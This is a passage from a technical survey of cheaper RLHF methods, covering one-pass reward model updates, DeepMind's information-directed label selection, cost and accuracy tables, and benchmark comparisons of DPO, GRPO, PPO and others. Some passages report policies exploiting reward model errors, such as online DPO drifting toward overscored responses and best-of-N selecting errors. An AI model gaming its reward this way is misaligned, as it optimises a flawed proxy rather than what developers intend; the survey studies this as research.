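A larger $\mu$ makes the difference easier to see but may go beyond the region where the gradient predicts it well. If only a limit $M$ on how fast the gradient changes is known, the two versions can safely differ in mean reward by only about $\varepsilon/(Md)$. The number of comparisons per step grows with the inverse square of that difference, as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, and the total grows as $d^3/\varepsilon^3$. This is a cautious estimate, and a smoother problem or one with only a few important directions would need far fewer comparisons. Even so, this method uses human comparisons, the most expensive part of the data, where others use automatic scoring.

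Majority votes can also favour the policy with the lower mean reward. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1, and another earns 10 in a fifth of attempts and 0 in the rest. The second policy's mean reward is 2, but under the Bradley–Terry model it wins only 42% of comparisons. A developer who wants the higher mean can ask several people to compare each pair of attempts, convert the share of votes into a reward gap with the inverse of the logistic function, and average the gaps. This requires still more labels and works only if the Bradley–Terry model is correct. A plain majority vote doesn't need that model, but it optimises win rate instead of mean reward.

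Each step takes very little computation, however, because it needs no backward pass, reward model or value network. The developer can also regenerate $u$ from a random seed instead of storing it. Zeroth-order methods are therefore most plausible for policies with few trainable parameters, such as small robot controllers, in environments where the closed form does not apply and comparisons are easy to collect.

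## Updating the reward model step by step instead of refitting it

Fitting a reward model takes a small share of the compute in one round of RLHF. The share grows when developers collect comparisons continually, because every refit uses all the comparisons collected so far. They can instead update the reward model once on each new comparison or small batch, without reusing old ones.

*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simple reward model trained this way has an error bound at least as good as earlier bounds for refitting. Researchers at Google DeepMind later updated a full-sized reward model and a policy after every 64 prompts. Their best version needed less than a tenth as many preference labels as training on a fixed dataset, though part of that reduction came from choosing which responses to compare.

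### Why each refit takes longer than the last

In the standard online loop described in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the developer adds every new comparison to a dataset and refits the reward model to the whole dataset in each iteration.

Suppose a developer collects comparisons in $R$ equal rounds and refits the reward model after each round with one pass over all the data so far. Together, the refits process $(R+1)/2$ times as many comparisons as a single pass over the final dataset. This factor is only 5.5 for ten rounds, but collecting 200,000 comparisons 64 at a time takes 3,125 rounds and raises it to 1,563. Starting each refit from the previous solution may reduce the number of passes, but every pass still covers all the data collected so far.

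A precise fit also takes more than one pass. Li and colleagues count on the order of $\log t$ passes to fit $t$ comparisons accurately enough that the remaining optimisation error does not matter, so the refit after comparison $t$ takes time of order $t \log t$. Refitting after every comparison takes total time of order $T^2 \log T$ for $T$ comparisons.

### Replacing old comparisons with a matrix

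The one-pass method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, $r(x,y) = w^\top f(x,y)$. In a language model, the features $f$ can be the numbers that enter the final layer, and $w$ the weights that turn them into a score. Let $z_t$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The loss on comparison $t$ is the usual one, and its gradient and second derivative have simple forms:

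$$\ell_t(w) = -\log \sigma(z_t^\top w), \qquad g_t = -\sigma(-z_t^\top w_t)\, z_t, \qquad \nabla^2 \ell_t(w) = \sigma'(z_t^\top w)\, z_t z_t^\top$$

where $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$.

Near its minimum, the sum of all past losses is shaped roughly like a bowl. A developer can describe a bowl by its lowest point and its curvature, without keeping the comparisons that produced it. The current weights $w_t$ serve as the lowest point, and a matrix $H_t$ records the curvature. An earlier method minimised the exact loss on the newest comparison plus this bowl:

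$$\ell_t(w) + \frac{1}{2\eta}\,(w - w_t)^\top H_t\, (w - w_t)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. This avoids going back over old data, but the logistic function in $\ell_t$ means that the problem has no closed-form solution, so each comparison still requires an iterative search.

Li and colleagues replace the newest loss with its second-order approximation, which uses only its slope and curvature at $w_t$. The whole expression is then quadratic, and a formula gives its minimum:

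$$M_t = H_t + \eta\, \sigma'(z_t^\top w_t)\, z_t z_t^\top, \qquad w' = w_t - \eta\, M_t^{-1} g_t$$

If $w'$ is longer than a set limit $B$, the method projects it back to the closest allowed point, with distance measured by $M_t$. The result is $w_{t+1}$. Finally, the method adds the curvature of the newest loss, calculated at the new weights, to the running total:

$$H_{t+1} = H_t + \sigma'(z_t^\top w_{t+1})\, z_t z_t^\top$$

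The starting value $H_1$ is a constant $\lambda$ times the identity matrix. The developer can now discard the comparison.

This update is online mirror descent applied to the reward model's parameters. It has no normalising constant because its penalty is quadratic, unlike the KL penalty in policy mirror descent.

### One update in numbers

Suppose a single feature has the values 0, 1 and 2 for the three responses A, B and C, so the correct weight is 1. The current weight is 0.5, the past curvature is 2 and $\eta = 1$. An annotator now prefers C to A, which the model gave a probability of 73%. The feature difference is 2, the gradient is $-2 \times 0.269 = -0.538$, and the curvature of the new loss is $4 \times 0.197 = 0.786$. The new weight is

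$$0.5 + \frac{0.538}{2 + 0.786} = 0.693$$

Minimising the exact loss plus the bowl would give 0.698, so the approximation introduces little error here. The curvature of the comparison at the new weight is 0.640, which raises the running total to 2.640. The table shows how the results change with the vote and the amount of past evidence.

| Past curvature | Vote | Weight after the formula | Weight after projection to [−1, 1] |
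|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | C over A | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | A over C | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| 200 | C over A | 0.503 | 0.503 |
| 0.1 | C over A | 1.107 | 1 |

A surprising vote moves the weight 2.7 times as far as an expected one. When the accumulated curvature is a hundred times larger, the step is about 70 times smaller, so one odd vote late in training has little effect. With many features, the matrix scales the step separately for each direction, so the weights can still move quickly when annotators judge a kind of difference they have seldom seen, even after thousands of other kinds of comparisons.

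### Time, storage and error bounds

Li and colleagues study three ways of collecting data. A developer may have no control over which comparisons arrive, choose them actively, or collect them from users after releasing the model.

| Data collection | Time, refitting | Time, one-pass | Storage, refitting | Storage, one-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given dataset | $T \log T$ | $T$ | $T$ | $T$ |
| Actively chosen | $T^2 \log T$ | $T$ | $T$ | constant |
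| From users | $T^2 \log T$ | $T$ | $T$ | constant |

The given dataset takes up storage of order $T$ before training starts, although the one-pass update uses each comparison only once. In the other two cases, doubling the number of comparisons doubles the one-pass time and slightly more than quadruples the refitting time.

The matrix also helps to choose comparisons. Active collection selects the pair with the largest $\sqrt{z^\top H_t^{-1} z}$, whose features differ most in directions that past comparisons have covered poorly. With user data, both responses must also be good because users read them, so the method shows the response with the highest estimated reward and a second one that scores well but differs from the first.

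The error bounds depend on $\kappa$, the largest value of $1/\sigma'$ over all possible pairs and weights. It measures how uninformative a vote can be when one response is almost certain to win. The value of $1/\sigma'$ is 9.5 for a reward gap of 2 and 150 for a gap of 5. Chen and colleagues designed SE-POPO to avoid this exponential growth with the reward range. Li and colleagues measured a $\kappa$ of about 172 during their own training, which corresponds to a gap of 5.1.

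With $d$ features, and leaving out logarithms, earlier analyses bound the error of the refitted weights by the order of $\kappa\sqrt{d}$. The one-pass bound is $\sqrt{\kappa d}$, measured on the same scale, which is smaller by a factor of 13 at the measured $\kappa$. These are upper bounds from different proofs, so the comparison does not show that refitting is less accurate. For actively chosen comparisons, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of

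$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}}$$

Earlier work on refitting had already reached this rate, so the only improvement in this case is in time and storage. With user data, the total shortfall over $T$ prompts is of order $d\sqrt{\kappa T}$, compared with $d\kappa\sqrt{T}$ in earlier work.

These bounds show how the error shrinks but are far too loose to predict its size. With 4,096 features, $\kappa = 172$ and 30,000 comparisons, the expression above is 310, while the rewards differ by only about 5. Reducing it to 1 would take 2.9 billion comparisons. The settings in the proof are similarly conservative. If the features and weights have length at most 1, the starting curvature $\lambda$ is about 1.1 million, and each comparison adds at most 1 in any direction. More than a million comparisons would have to lie along the same direction before the data outweighed $\lambda$ there.

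### When the features are fixed, refitting is already fast

The orders in the table leave out the number of features, $d$, which greatly affects the amount of computation. A matrix for 4,096 features has 16.8 million entries, as many numbers as 4,096 stored feature differences. Inverting it from scratch for each update would take on the order of 69 billion operations. Because each comparison changes the matrix in only one direction, the Sherman–Morrison formula can update the inverse directly, with work of order $d^2$ instead of $d^3$.

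A refit needs no matrix, and if the features never change, the developer can compute them once and save them. One pass over a saved comparison then takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations. Refitting after each of 6,400 comparisons, with about nine passes over the data each time, takes around 3 trillion operations. A language model with 8 billion parameters uses about that many to process 200 tokens. So in the setting the theory covers, refitting takes little compute if the developer saves the features.

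Refitting takes a lot of computation when the whole network is being trained, because the features change and every old text must go through the network again. The exact one-pass method is unusable in this case, since its matrix $M$ would have a row and column for each of billions of parameters. Li and colleagues therefore approximate the step $v = M^{-1}g$ with three iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying $M$ by a vector. Software can compute this product by differentiating the loss twice, without writing out the matrix.

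The function whose curvature equals the accumulated matrix is also hard to obtain, so the practical version uses the curvature of the current loss plus a damping term. The damping shortens the step by the same rule in every direction and increases during training up to a fixed limit. It approximates the overall growth of past evidence but cannot capture which directions that evidence covered. The error bounds do not apply to this version.

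### The Llama and Qwen experiments

Li and colleagues trained reward models on last-layer features from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On 30,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, the one-pass method had lower loss and higher test accuracy than ordinary fitting with stochastic gradient descent. It also did better on both measures with Llama on a mixture of preference datasets.

Most developers train with Adam, and the gap narrowed when both methods used it. Li and colleagues suggest that Adam already captures some curvature information, which leaves less for their method to add. The accuracy advantage over plain gradient descent is therefore a poor guide to the gain in ordinary training.

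In a second experiment, each method could use only 6,400 comparisons, in batches of 8. The table gives training time and accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Fitting and selection | Llama accuracy | Llama time | Qwen accuracy | Qwen time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random | 69.5% | 4,876 s | 67.4% | 4,653 s |
| Ordinary, active | 69.8% | 4,982 s | 67.3% | 4,701 s |
| One-pass, random | 69.0% | 1,456 s | 66.8% | 1,312 s |
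| One-pass, active | 70.4% | 1,489 s | 67.1% | 1,325 s |

The one-pass method was 3.3 to 3.6 times as fast as ordinary fitting. The accuracies have margins of 0.3 to 0.6 points, so the methods were about equally accurate, except that active selection probably helped the one-pass method on Llama. On Qwen, ordinary fitting with random selection had the highest average.

The measured speed-up is far smaller than would be expected in theory if the baseline refit the model on all comparisons so far after every batch. With 800 batches, even one pass per refit would process 400 times as many comparisons as the one-pass method. The baseline in this experiment therefore probably used much less computation than the one in the theory.

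A third experiment simulated a released model that learns from its users. The policy, Llama-3.2-1B, went through the prompts in 20 stages and wrote 64 responses to each. An 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the users. Showing the best response with another high-scoring one earned more reward than showing random pairs, the top two, or the best and the worst. One-pass and ordinary fitting performed about equally well when they used the same selection rule.

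Li and colleagues also tried updating all the parameters of a 1-billion-parameter reward model in this setting. The one-pass method again performed about as well as ordinary fitting. Of their experiments, only this one covers the case where repeated refits would take a lot of compute, and it used a small model.

### Updating both models after every 64 prompts

Google DeepMind tested step-by-step updates on larger networks in experiments published in March 2026. The researchers updated the reward model and the policy in turn, without the indirect gradient term that bilevel methods add. Both models started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters.

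During training, a simulator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human data made the choices instead of people, according to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review of the work in the newsletter The Weekly Salt. The main measure was how often the trained policy's responses beat those of the starting model. The researchers compared four versions.

| Version | Policy that writes the compared responses | Pair for each prompt | Reward model |
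|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | Trained on all labels before policy training |
| Periodic | Replaced every 400 batches | Random | Retrained from the start on all labels so far |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of 16 | One step per batch |
| Information-directed | Current policy | The two of 16 with the least certain comparison | One step per batch, plus an uncertainty model |

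The offline version also takes one gradient step per batch of labels and passes over them once, so its reward model uses as much compute per label as the online version's. Only the periodic version trains again on old labels. Each of its rounds adds 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, so a run with 200,000 labels would take about eight rounds and process roughly 4.5 times as many comparisons as a single pass.

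In the online version, the policy generates 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the simulator compares two responses per prompt. The reward model takes one gradient step on the 64 choices. The policy then takes a step on the same prompts, using the compared pair and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. It takes a second step on 64 new prompts, which need no labels because the reward model scores all the responses. A batch of 64 labels therefore supports training on 128 prompts, with 2,048 responses to choose from.

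A policy trained directly on the choices cannot use unlabelled responses in this way, which may explain why DeepMind's versions without a reward model were not competitive with the online version, though they improved somewhat on offline training. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' simulation with users, DPO did better than their random-selection baseline but earned less reward than PPO with a reward model and their selection rule.

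Neither result contradicts the large gains from online DPO on chat tasks. In those experiments, a separate, fully trained reward model labelled the new responses, so the policy was never trained on a limited number of choices.

### A small positive nudge

The policy update in the DeepMind experiments is a form of REINFORCE. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the reward signal is the reward model's estimate of the probability that $y$ wins, minus one half:

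$$\big(\hat P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

The nudge is the small positive constant $\epsilon$. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to an anchor, a moving average of the policy's past parameters. Like other moving references, the anchor limits how quickly the policy changes but not how far it eventually moves.

Without the nudge, online training improved at first and then collapsed. The researchers tried keeping a version from before the collapse and lowering the learning rate to delay it, but each gave a lower win rate than adding the nudge.

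Each pair enters the update in both orders. If the first response has a 70% chance of winning, the signals without the nudge are 0.2 for the first response and −0.2 for the second. With an illustrative nudge of $\epsilon = 0.05$, they become 0.25 and −0.15, so the update pushes the first response up more strongly than it pushes the second down. If the chance is 52%, the signals with the same nudge are 0.07 and 0.03, and both responses gain probability.

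The identity behind REINFORCE implies that adding a constant to every signal does not change the average gradient when the responses are random samples from the policy. The nudge must therefore work through the ways real training differs from this ideal. The policy trains partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, the software clips large gradients, and each step has a finite size. As in DPO, pushing a response down can also raise the probability of text that the policy would never normally write. Slightly favoring the policy's own samples probably keeps it closer to text that the reward model can score reliably.

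### Choosing pairs on which the reward models disagree

The information-directed version tries to collect votes only on pairs of responses where the vote will change the reward model, so it needs to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The reward model may predict with high certainty that two responses are equally good, in which case the vote could go either way and changes the model little. A vote is informative when the model's estimates are too uncertain to show which response is better.

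The researchers measured the second kind with an epistemic neural network, which produces many plausible rewards for the same response. It adds 100 small networks on top of the reward model's main network. Each small network has a fixed part with random weights and a part that learns from the choices. On familiar kinds of response, the learned parts correct for the random ones, so the predictions agree. On unfamiliar kinds, the learned parts don't fully correct for the random ones, so the predictions differ.

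For each prompt, the 16 responses form 120 possible pairs. Each of the 100 networks predicts the probability that one response in a pair beats the other, and the method selects the pair whose predictions have the highest variance for labeling. The variance is zero if all the networks predict 50%, but 0.16 if half predict 90% and half predict 10%, even though the average is 50% in both cases.

In one of the DeepMind examples, the task is to say whether a comment about water in food is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral". Choosing two responses at random would often waste a label on a pair like the first.

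In practice, Li and colleagues use a cruder rule for active collection, pairing the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards, because calculating the uncertainty from their matrix would take too long. This avoids comparing near-duplicates, but the reward model may already predict the winner with high confidence. The DeepMind networks make it practical to measure uncertainty directly because they share the main network, which does most of the computation. They add less than 5% to the number of parameters, and training them leaves the main network unchanged.

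*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach earlier, fitting a reward model as feedback arrived and using an epistemic neural network to choose the questions. Its best method, double Thompson sampling, draws plausible reward functions at random and compares responses that do well under them. It reached high performance with far fewer questions than methods without such exploration.

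### A tenfold saving in labels

The information-directed version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The periodic version and the plain online version both improved on offline training, but The Weekly Salt notes that neither matched the information-directed version. Fresh responses and frequent updates therefore explain only part of the reduction in labels.

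The researchers also give a much larger figure. They fitted a curve to the win rate of each method as a function of the number of labels $n$:

$$\text{win rate} = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Extending the curves, they project that the information-directed version with a million labels would match offline training with a billion, a 1,000-fold saving.

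No experiment has measured this saving, and projecting it requires extending the offline curve 5,000-fold beyond 200,000 labels. Together with the tenfold saving at 20,000, it implies that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed version, and a small error in either exponent would change the projection greatly. A win rate close to 100% against the starting model is also hard to interpret, because it barely distinguishes a good policy from an excellent one.

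The tenfold saving is better supported, but it also depends on one simulator. The simulator gives consistent answers, and its preferences may be easier for a reward model to learn than those of many different people. Disagreement among annotators would affect all four versions, though not necessarily to the same degree. The researchers did give the offline version one advantage by choosing the checkpoint with the highest win rate on the test set.

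Using fewer labels may not reduce computation, because the information-directed version generates 32 responses for every label. The table lists estimated forward passes per label, assuming that all networks are the same size and leaving out the small uncertainty networks.

| | Offline | Information-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Generating responses | 4 | 32 |
| Scoring responses | 2 | 48 |
| Updating the reward model | 6 | 6 |
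| Updating the policy, including the anchor | 8 | 32 |
| Total per label | 20 | 118 |
| Total at equal win rate | 4.0 million | 2.4 million |

At the same win rate, the information-directed version needs about 40% less arithmetic. Running time may fall by less than that, because generating responses is the slowest part and the number of responses falls only from 800,000 to 640,000.

This result depends on updating the reward model step by step. At the end of a run with 20,000 labels, refitting it once on all of them would take about 120,000 forward passes, 16 times as many as everything else in the last batch. Refitting after each of the 313 batches would add about 19 million forward passes to a run that otherwise takes 2.4 million.

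Unlike human annotators, a simulator also returns labels immediately. If people took ten minutes to label each batch of 64 comparisons, 313 batches would add 52 hours of waiting, unless the developer let the policy continue training on slightly old labels. Offline training can collect all its labels in parallel before it starts, and periodic training would pause for only one set of labels per 400 batches. A developer with slow annotators might therefore use larger batches, although some comparisons would then be chosen with an older reward model.

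## How the methods compare on cost, accuracy and convergence

Each of the seven shortcuts saves something different, so they can't be ranked on a single measure. The table describes each one in its usual form. For comparison, PPO keeps four models in memory, or 10 stored numbers per parameter, and generates at least one new response per prompt at each step. "One dataset" means enough human comparisons to fit a reward model once or, for DPO, the policy itself.

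| Method | What it replaces | Models in memory (stored numbers per parameter) | New responses per prompt | Human comparisons | Strongest guarantee and main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Policy optimisation, with a formula | Policy, reference (5, or 4 with saved reference probabilities) | None | One dataset | Finds the RLHF optimum if the data cover every response and the network can represent that optimum | Gives probability to responses missing from the data |
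| Online DPO | The same, on fresh responses | Policy, reference, reward model (6) | 2–16 | One dataset, or one label per new pair | With XPO's bonus, 4 times the comparisons halve the shortfall, if the network can represent the optimum | Never samples the best response |
| Mirror descent | The normalising constant, with a subtraction or an average | Policy, reward model (5, or 6 with a reference) | 1–16 | One dataset | With REBEL, 8 times the responses halve the shortfall, if log-probabilities and rewards are weighted sums of the same features | Drifts from the reference and exploits reward errors |
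| RLOO, GRPO | The value network, with a group average | Policy, reward model, reference (6) | 2–64 | One dataset | RLOO's gradient is correct on average if the current policy wrote the responses | Noisy updates on long tasks |
| Best-of-N | Training, with selection | Reference, reward model (2) | N for every answer | One dataset | Smallest possible order of shortfall, if uniform coverage is as good as average coverage | Selects the reward model's errors when N is large |
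| Bilevel | Re-solving for the policy at every reward update | Single loop: two policies, two value networks, reward model (20). SAIL: policy, reference (5) | 1–2 | Continual, or one dataset for SAIL | 4 times the samples halve the squared hypergradient, if the networks can represent the best policy and its values | Favours responses that are easy to tell apart |
| One-pass reward updates | Refitting on old comparisons | Reward model in training (4), plus the policy's models | 2–32 per label | Continual, each used once | Error bound at least as good as earlier ones for refitting, if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features | Policy collapses while both models change |

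The methods cannot be ranked by the rates in their guarantees, because the guarantees cover different things. XPO's rate is stated in terms of human comparisons and REBEL's in terms of generated responses, and four times as many labels can easily cost more than eight times as many responses. RLOO's guarantee covers the direction of a single step and does not limit the number of steps. The bilevel method's guarantee is for reaching a stationary point, which may be a poor solution.

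### Results for the three-response example

The next table shows how the methods perform on the same problem, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. The score is the mean reward minus the KL divergence from the original reference policy.

| Policy | A | B | C | Mean reward | KL | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
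| RLHF optimum, also DPO with full data and one exact mirror-descent step | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| DPO, C never compared | 0.304 | 0.496 | 0.200 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Online DPO, two exact rounds with an updated reference | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Mirror descent, one mean-reward step | 0.225 | 0.322 | 0.453 | 1.23 | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| RLOO, one noise-free gradient step | 0.375 | 0.349 | 0.276 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
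| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.590 | 1.53 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| Bilevel, a policy with a lower upper-level loss than the optimum | 0.38 | 0 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| One-pass reward update after one vote, then the exact policy | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 | 1.16 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the reward model starts with half the correct weight, so its rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the best policy for those rewards scores 0.94. One vote for C over A raises the weight to 0.693 and the score to 1.00. More votes would bring the score closer to 1.03, and more gradient steps would bring RLOO's score closer to 1.03 too. When C is missing from the data, more training would not help DPO because the loss is already at its minimum, and improving the policy would require a comparison that includes C.

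Best-of-4 and the updated reference, by contrast, fall short because their targets differ from RLHF's. Both give C more probability than the optimum does. Best-of-N reaches its highest score here, 1.00, at N = 3 and drops to 0.50 at N = 16, below the untrained policy. The updated reference has the highest mean reward in the table, so a developer who trusted the rewards completely would prefer it.

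The example leaves out sampling noise and shared parameters, which cause much of the trouble in real training, so it cannot replace experiments.

### The OXRL experiments

Researchers usually test a new method on their own models, data and code, which makes results hard to compare across papers. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) did about 240 training runs of Qwen 2.5 models in a single framework, OXRL, keeping everything but the algorithm as similar as possible. The main task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the training problems, and supervised training used the dataset's worked solutions.

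The table gives the percentage of correct answers. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad. SimPO drops the reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by its length. SGRPO is a GRPO variant that samples four responses per problem.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
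| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | | |

At 1.5 billion parameters, online training with SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points. Li suggests that a model of this size solves enough problems to learn from its own successes. Plain supervised training also beat DPO, by 5 points, so preference pairs may not be the best use of worked solutions.

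At 0.5 billion parameters, SGRPO did slightly worse than the best offline method and took 46 times as long (183 minutes compared with 4). It also used two GPUs instead of one, so it took about 90 times the GPU-hours. This ratio is probably not typical, because SGRPO needed only 84 minutes for the model three times as large. On that model, it took about 4 times as long as DPO and 8 times the GPU-hours. These figures cover only training and exclude generating DPO's pairs.

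Li also compared plain DPO with 19 variants, running each method five times at 1.5 billion parameters. No variant was significantly better than plain DPO after correction for the 19 comparisons. The best, ORPO, scored 53.9% against plain DPO's 49.8%, and SimPO was significantly worse at 38.2%. Li puts the smallest detectable difference at 1 point, but plain DPO's results varied by more than 2 points from run to run. With only five runs per method, a difference had to exceed about 6 points to count as significant, so the test could easily miss smaller gains.

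SimPO's poor result conflicts with *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey that recommends SimPO as the default for most developers. Li may have put SimPO at a disadvantage by using the same β of 0.1 as for DPO, even though SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length.

At 7 billion parameters, the offline ranking almost reversed, with SimPO moving from last to first and supervised training from first to last. Much of this change came from answer format, because the main score counts an answer only if it has the expected format. When Li also accepted correct answers in other formats, DPO led with 85.0%, while SimPO scored 81.0% and supervised training 80.3%. The choice of method mattered far less outside the training task. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the best and worst of five methods was 19.3 points on GSM8K and 0.5 points on the harder MATH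 problems.

The study covers one model family and mostly mathematics, and its preference pairs involve no human judgement. At 7 billion parameters, Li trained only small adapters (sets of added parameters) and did no online training. A software error made repeated offline runs identical. Li fixed the error and repeated the runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters but not at 7 billion, so the reversed ranking depends on effectively one run per method.

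### Tests on human preferences

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. Every algorithm had the same tuning budget of up to 27 combinations of settings per task. The policies and the reward model had 2 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model judged each policy against its starting point on 200 prompts. The table shows win rates for some of the algorithms.

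| Method | Summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| Online DPO | 69% | 69% |
| Training on best-of-N winners | 68% | 58% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

With 200 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the top three methods are hard to rank. The judge was also right only 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a policy that always wrote the better answer would win only about 70% of these comparisons, so differences among good methods would look small.

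PPO's low rank contrasts with the earlier *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), which reported that PPO beat DPO in every experiment on dialogue and programming. It attributed PPO's best results to several settings, including normalised advantages, large batches and a reference policy that follows a moving average. Spangher and colleagues instead tuned PPO's learning rate, KL weight and sampling temperature. They also used a different kind of DPO, which collected new preferences during training. Another 2024 study, cited in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, found that better preference data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by only 2.5%.

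The comparison also depends on how long training runs. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo et al., 2026) compared offline DPO with GRPO on Anthropic's dialogues. While the policies were still close to the reference, DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence. As training continued, DPO kept getting better at predicting preferences on held-out pairs, but its win rate peaked and then fell. GRPO's win rate rose throughout the range tested. Accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore unreliable for deciding when to stop DPO training.

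Fresh responses do not always help, however. In *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, offline DPO settled about 0.6 above the baseline score, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the external reward model, which scored the responses for both methods. Online training let the policy move towards responses that the reward model scored too highly, and the fixed dataset limited this effect in offline training.

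### When a cheaper step loses and when it wins

A cheaper step saves time only if the number of steps grows by a smaller factor, and published measurements include cases of both kinds.

GRPO has the cheaper step in a comparison with PrePO, from *Skip What You Can Predict* (2026). PrePO tries to move the policy as far with one batch as several ordinary updates would, partly by predicting where those updates would lead. Its steps take about 1.5 times as long. Suppose that a GRPO step takes 60 seconds and a PrePO step takes 90, and that PrePO needs 3.5 times fewer steps to reach the same score:

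- GRPO: 350 steps × 60 seconds = 5.8 hours
- PrePO: 100 steps × 90 seconds = 2.5 hours

The method that uses less compute per step is worse overall by a factor of 2.3. In the paper's measurements on three models, PrePO needed 3.2 to 4.9 times fewer steps and 2.1 to 3.4 times less time.

Extra computation on each batch is worthwhile when responses are slow to generate. PrePO runs three backward passes instead of one in steps that make a prediction, but its steps take only 1.5 times as long as GRPO's because generation takes most of the time. If training takes a quarter of a GRPO step, tripling it makes the step 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.5 times as long. An earlier method, SFPO, runs the extra updates in full. According to *Slow-Fast Policy Optimization* (2025), it reached GRPO's best accuracy 2.6 to 4.2 times as fast as GRPO did.

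The cheaper step wins when it gives up something that training did not need. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes experiments in which GRPO with two responses per prompt matched or beat GRPO with 16 on most reasoning benchmarks. Its explanation is that most of the useful signal comes from the contrast between a better and a worse response, as in DPO. For 128 prompts, at 6 forward passes per response, the costs per step are:

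- 16 responses: 128 × 16 × 6 = 12,288 forward passes
- 2 responses: 128 × 2 × 6 = 1,536 forward passes

The smaller group would still use less computation as long as it needed fewer than eight times as many steps. Its advantage in time is smaller. Suppose a step with 16 responses takes 60 seconds, including 20 spent waiting for a few long responses, and the smaller group waits just as long. The other 40 seconds fall to 5, so the smaller group's step takes 25 seconds. It then saves time only if it needs fewer than 2.4 times as many steps.

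Published compute figures also need careful comparison. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) lists 2 GPU-hours for DPO, 6.5 for REINFORCE++ (another method without a value network) and 12 for SPPO. But SPPO trained on six times as many examples as DPO (60,000 against 10,000), so the two methods took the same training time per example. The SPPO figure also excludes the time spent generating its responses. The paper's own method, DMAPO, trains for 0.6 hours but first needs 13.2 hours of generation and scoring.

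Methods that use the same number of prompts can also require different amounts of computation. In the set-up of *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), XPO generates 16 responses per prompt and has a judge evaluate each one. INPO, a method for finding a Nash equilibrium, generates 8 but requires 20 evaluations.

### Choosing a method by its main constraint

**Scarce labels.** A developer with few human comparisons should usually fit a reward model and use it to score many new responses, because DPO learns only from the labelled pairs. Choosing which pairs to label also helps, and it contributed to a tenfold saving in the DeepMind experiments. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that extra responses cost little compared with labels. Eight responses to a prompt give 28 possible pairs, and the developer can pay to label only the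 most useful ones.

The value of a label also depends on who provides it. Liu and colleagues describe models in which each annotator has a reliability that multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. When two responses are nearly equal in quality, doubling the reliability makes a label about four times as informative, so a careful annotator may be worth a much higher wage.

At two bytes per stored number, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 160 gigabytes of memory for PPO, 96 for RLOO and 64 for DPO with saved reference probabilities, not counting intermediate results. Best-of-N needs 32 gigabytes and no training, but it suits only models with few users. Any of the three training methods needs less memory if it trains small adapters instead of the full model. Li found no detectable difference in accuracy between adapters and full training at 3 billion parameters.

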